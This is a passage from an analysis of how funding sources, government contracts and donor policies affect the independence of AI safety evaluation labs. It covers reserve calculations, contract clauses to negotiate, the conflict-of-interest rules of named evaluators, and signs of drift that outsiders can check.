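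More advocacy is not necessarily a sign of independence either. Chaves and colleagues point out that government money gives a nonprofit a reason to lobby for more of it. A safety lab that spent all year asking Congress to expand a government testing programme would count as very active in these studies, even if it had stopped criticising the agency that ran the programme. Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues, in *Advocacy on a Tightrope*, describe evidence that nonprofits with relatively more public funding cooperate more with officials and confront them less. For a safety lab, confrontation includes publishing results that embarrass its funder.

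The evidence on goals comes mostly from case studies. Chaves and colleagues cite a study of rape crisis centres and women's shelters, which had begun by challenging the authorities. With government funding, they hired more educated staff and standardised their services, but lost much of their ideological character. Nonprofits in an Ohio county moved effort from services and advocacy to writing grant applications and documenting need, without anyone threatening them.

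Government money seems to have little effect on private giving. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations* combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.06 between government grants and donations. Even 0.06 would explain less than half a percent of the variation in donations. *Government support and charitable donations* reports that about two thirds of earlier estimates were negative, meaning donors gave less when governments gave more. Both findings can be true if most of the negative effects are small.

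Lab A therefore doesn't need to reduce its donations line much when it wins a contract. But it should keep its fundraisers, because American arts and social-service charities have tended to cut fundraising after receiving government grants.

None of this research is about AI labs, and findings about a church that registers voters are a poor guide to a lab that tests AI models for weapons knowledge. Still, the research suggests that a lab should worry more about which topics it discusses and whom it avoids criticising than about falling silent altogether.

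### How many months of reserves?

Suppose Lab A's largest payer provides 40% of its income, or $8 million a year, and leaves with one month's notice. If a replacement takes 13 months to start paying, about as long as in the SABER example, the lab goes without that income for 12 months. To continue unchanged, it needs $8 million in reserve, or 4.8 months of its total spending.

The general rule is:

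months of spending in reserve = largest payer's share of income × months without that income.

A payer with 25% of the income would require three months of reserves. A payer with 96% would require eleven and a half.

Cutting costs reduces the amount a lab needs, but managers don't start cutting until they accept that the payer is not coming back. If Lab A waits three months and then saves $250,000 a month by dismissing about ten people, it needs $5.5 million instead of $8 million, not counting severance pay.

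Contract fees are too small to build that reserve. At a 7% fee, $5 million of contracts a year would bring in $350,000, so saving $5.5 million would take almost 16 years. A donor has to provide the reserve and should agree in writing that the lab can hold it unspent.

The ban on Anthropic showed that federal agencies should count as one payer in this formula. Philanthropy Roundtable, which promotes private giving, cites the US freeze on federal grants in January 2025 as an example of how exposed some nonprofits are.

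A lab should keep the reserve meant to cover a lost payer in low-risk investments. Epoch AI invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. That is sensible if AI booms, but in a crash the lab's investments could fall together with the fortunes of donors who got rich from technology. An evaluator that held these stocks would also profit from the success of companies it tests.

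### Six clauses to negotiate

The table describes usual US practice. Prototype agreements leave more room for negotiation than standard contracts do.

| Clause | What the government usually wants | Better terms for the lab | Price of insisting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | In defence work, approval before the lab releases anything | Written agreement that the work is fundamental research, or a 30-day review with narrow grounds for cuts | The agency may give its most sensitive questions to someone else |
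| Data and inventions | A free licence to inventions, and broad rights to data and software it pays for | The lab builds its main tools with donors' money first and lists them in the contract as its own | Donors pay for the tools, and the lab must keep records to prove it |
| Permitted uses | At the Pentagon, any lawful use of AI services | The lab delivers findings instead of a model; if it must deliver a model, the contract lists the uses and names someone independent to settle disputes | No contract, or retaliation of the kind Anthropic faced |
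| Termination for convenience | The right to leave at any time, paying for completed work and reasonable closing costs but not lost future profit | 90 days' notice, with reserved computing listed as a closing cost | The agency must set aside more money at the start, so it may order less work |
| Security classification | The power to decide which information is secret | A separate contract for secret work, and a list of likely secret topics before signing | A second set of rooms and computers, and staff with clearances |
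| Exclusivity | Conflict-of-interest limits, such as a ban on bidding for work the lab helped to define | A ban that covers one named project and ends after two years | Some advisory work goes to competitors |

A lab can estimate what a clause costs by multiplying the value of the contracts by how much the clause lowers its chance of winning them. If insisting on publication reduces Lab A's chance of winning $5 million a year in contracts from 40% to 30%, the clause costs $500,000 a year on average. That is about nine days of the lab's spending and probably worth paying. If the chance falls to 5%, the clause costs $1.75 million a year, and the lab has to decide whether it wants to be in that market at all.

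The lab should negotiate hardest over its right to publish. A workable clause would let the agency remove dangerous details but not conclusions. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute has suggested a similar rule for evaluators, under which they should explain a test's purpose and method but may withhold weapons data and details of how to get past a model's safeguards. The contract should also let the lab publish if the agency misses the review deadline.

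Ownership of inventions is a good concession to offer in return, at least for a nonprofit lab that gives its tools away. The lab should still check that it can reuse its test questions, because a customer that owns them could stop it from running the same test on a competitor's model.

The termination clause may not cover all of a lab's costs. When an agency funds a cost-reimbursement contract in instalments, it normally owes no more than it has already obligated, even for the costs of ending the contract. If Lab B reserved $50 million of computing for a contract on which the agency had obligated only $2 million, it could recover at most $2 million.

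Classification is the hardest risk to contain once work has begun, because one secret result can restrict a whole team. The lab could put secret work in a separate legal entity with its own staff, computers and bank account. Chaves and colleagues cite a nonprofit that split in two because its advocacy clashed with its role as a government contractor. A split protects the public half only if that half could survive without the contracting half's income.

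### Whose money safety organisations refuse

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments of AI developers, and it no longer takes donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding.

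Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes nearly the opposite approach. It generally charges its clients a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It argues that evaluation should become a proper industry in which evaluators earn fair pay. It won't accept payment that depends on an evaluation's result, or grants and investments from organisations whose models it evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation.

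Apollo's rules remove the crudest incentives, but a client can still decline to hire it again. METR avoids that problem, but others have to pay for work that saves rich companies money. FAR.AI's compromise limits both problems. It charges for-profit developers market rates where practical but caps their combined share of its revenue at 10%, according to *We are committed to transparency*. For Lab A, that cap would be $2 million a year, and under the formula above it would need only 1.2 months of reserves to cover the loss of every developer at once.

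FAR.AI keeps the right to publish findings that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a company has fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect the company from competition. It signs confidentiality agreements, so it often can't discuss tests of unreleased models, but it promises never to sign one that would stop it from commenting freely on publicly available models. Any evaluator could make the same promise and lose little by it.

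These policies mostly guard against influence from AI companies, but the largest funder is often a foundation. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, is a partial exception. Its co-founder Miles Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of its funding. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI company employees. That limit is still high, since losing a donor who provides 49% of the funding could force most small nonprofits to close.

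A lab can receive money through an intermediary instead of directly from the payer. The AI Safety Fund pools money from foundations and AI developers, and the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, administers it. As with the Alignment Project, pooling gives each company less control over researchers, but the fund's rules still shape the research. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limits awards to research on models already deployed, which excludes research done early enough for a warning to delay a release.

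Outsiders can check all this if public lists of funders are detailed enough. METR names its donors without amounts, so an outsider can't work out how much it depends on any of them. Epoch AI publishes dates and amounts for most large donations, but not how much clients such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay. MATS's *Financial Transparency* is unusually thorough for a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, because it includes free computing credits from AI companies as well as cash. A good list would give every payer's share of income, including the estimated value of free computing and model access.

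### Signs of drift that outsiders can check

Funding is the easiest sign to track, although the figures can be old. FAR.AI publishes its tax filings, but the latest on its page covers 2024. An outsider who relied on tax filings might not learn that one payer had become dominant until after the lab had hired a team to serve it.

Job advertisements appear sooner. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which anyone could use to track the share of jobs in safety research and in government sales. For a smaller lab, saving the careers page twice a year would be enough. A sudden run of jobs that require security clearances would be worth asking the director about.

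Policy changes can also be warning signs. METR has made its rule on employee donations stricter, but loosening it soon after a large gift would be a bad sign, as would quietly dropping a promise to publish. A change of legal form is worth investigating but isn't necessarily a bad sign. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can pursue a social purpose as well as profit. It called this the best way to achieve its mission, but such a company can sell shares, so outsiders should now ask who owns Apollo's.

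The most useful check is to compare how a lab treats the organizations that pay it with how it treats everyone else. If it publishes results on four developers' models within a month of release, but takes six months to publish results on a fifth developer that pays it and leaves out the failures, the money may be the reason. The lab might also have a good explanation, such as getting access to the model late, and it should be able to show the dates it got access.

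To judge whether defence money has changed a lab's research topics, the outsider needs to compare the lab with similar labs that don't take it. Suppose cyberattacks account for 20% of a lab's papers before it wins a defence contract and 50% two years later. The contract may not explain the whole rise, because AI models also became much better at hacking and everyone started studying it. If the share at the similar labs rose from 20% to 35%, the contract might explain the other 15 points. With only ten papers a year, even that difference could be chance, so the outsider should also ask which projects the lab dropped.
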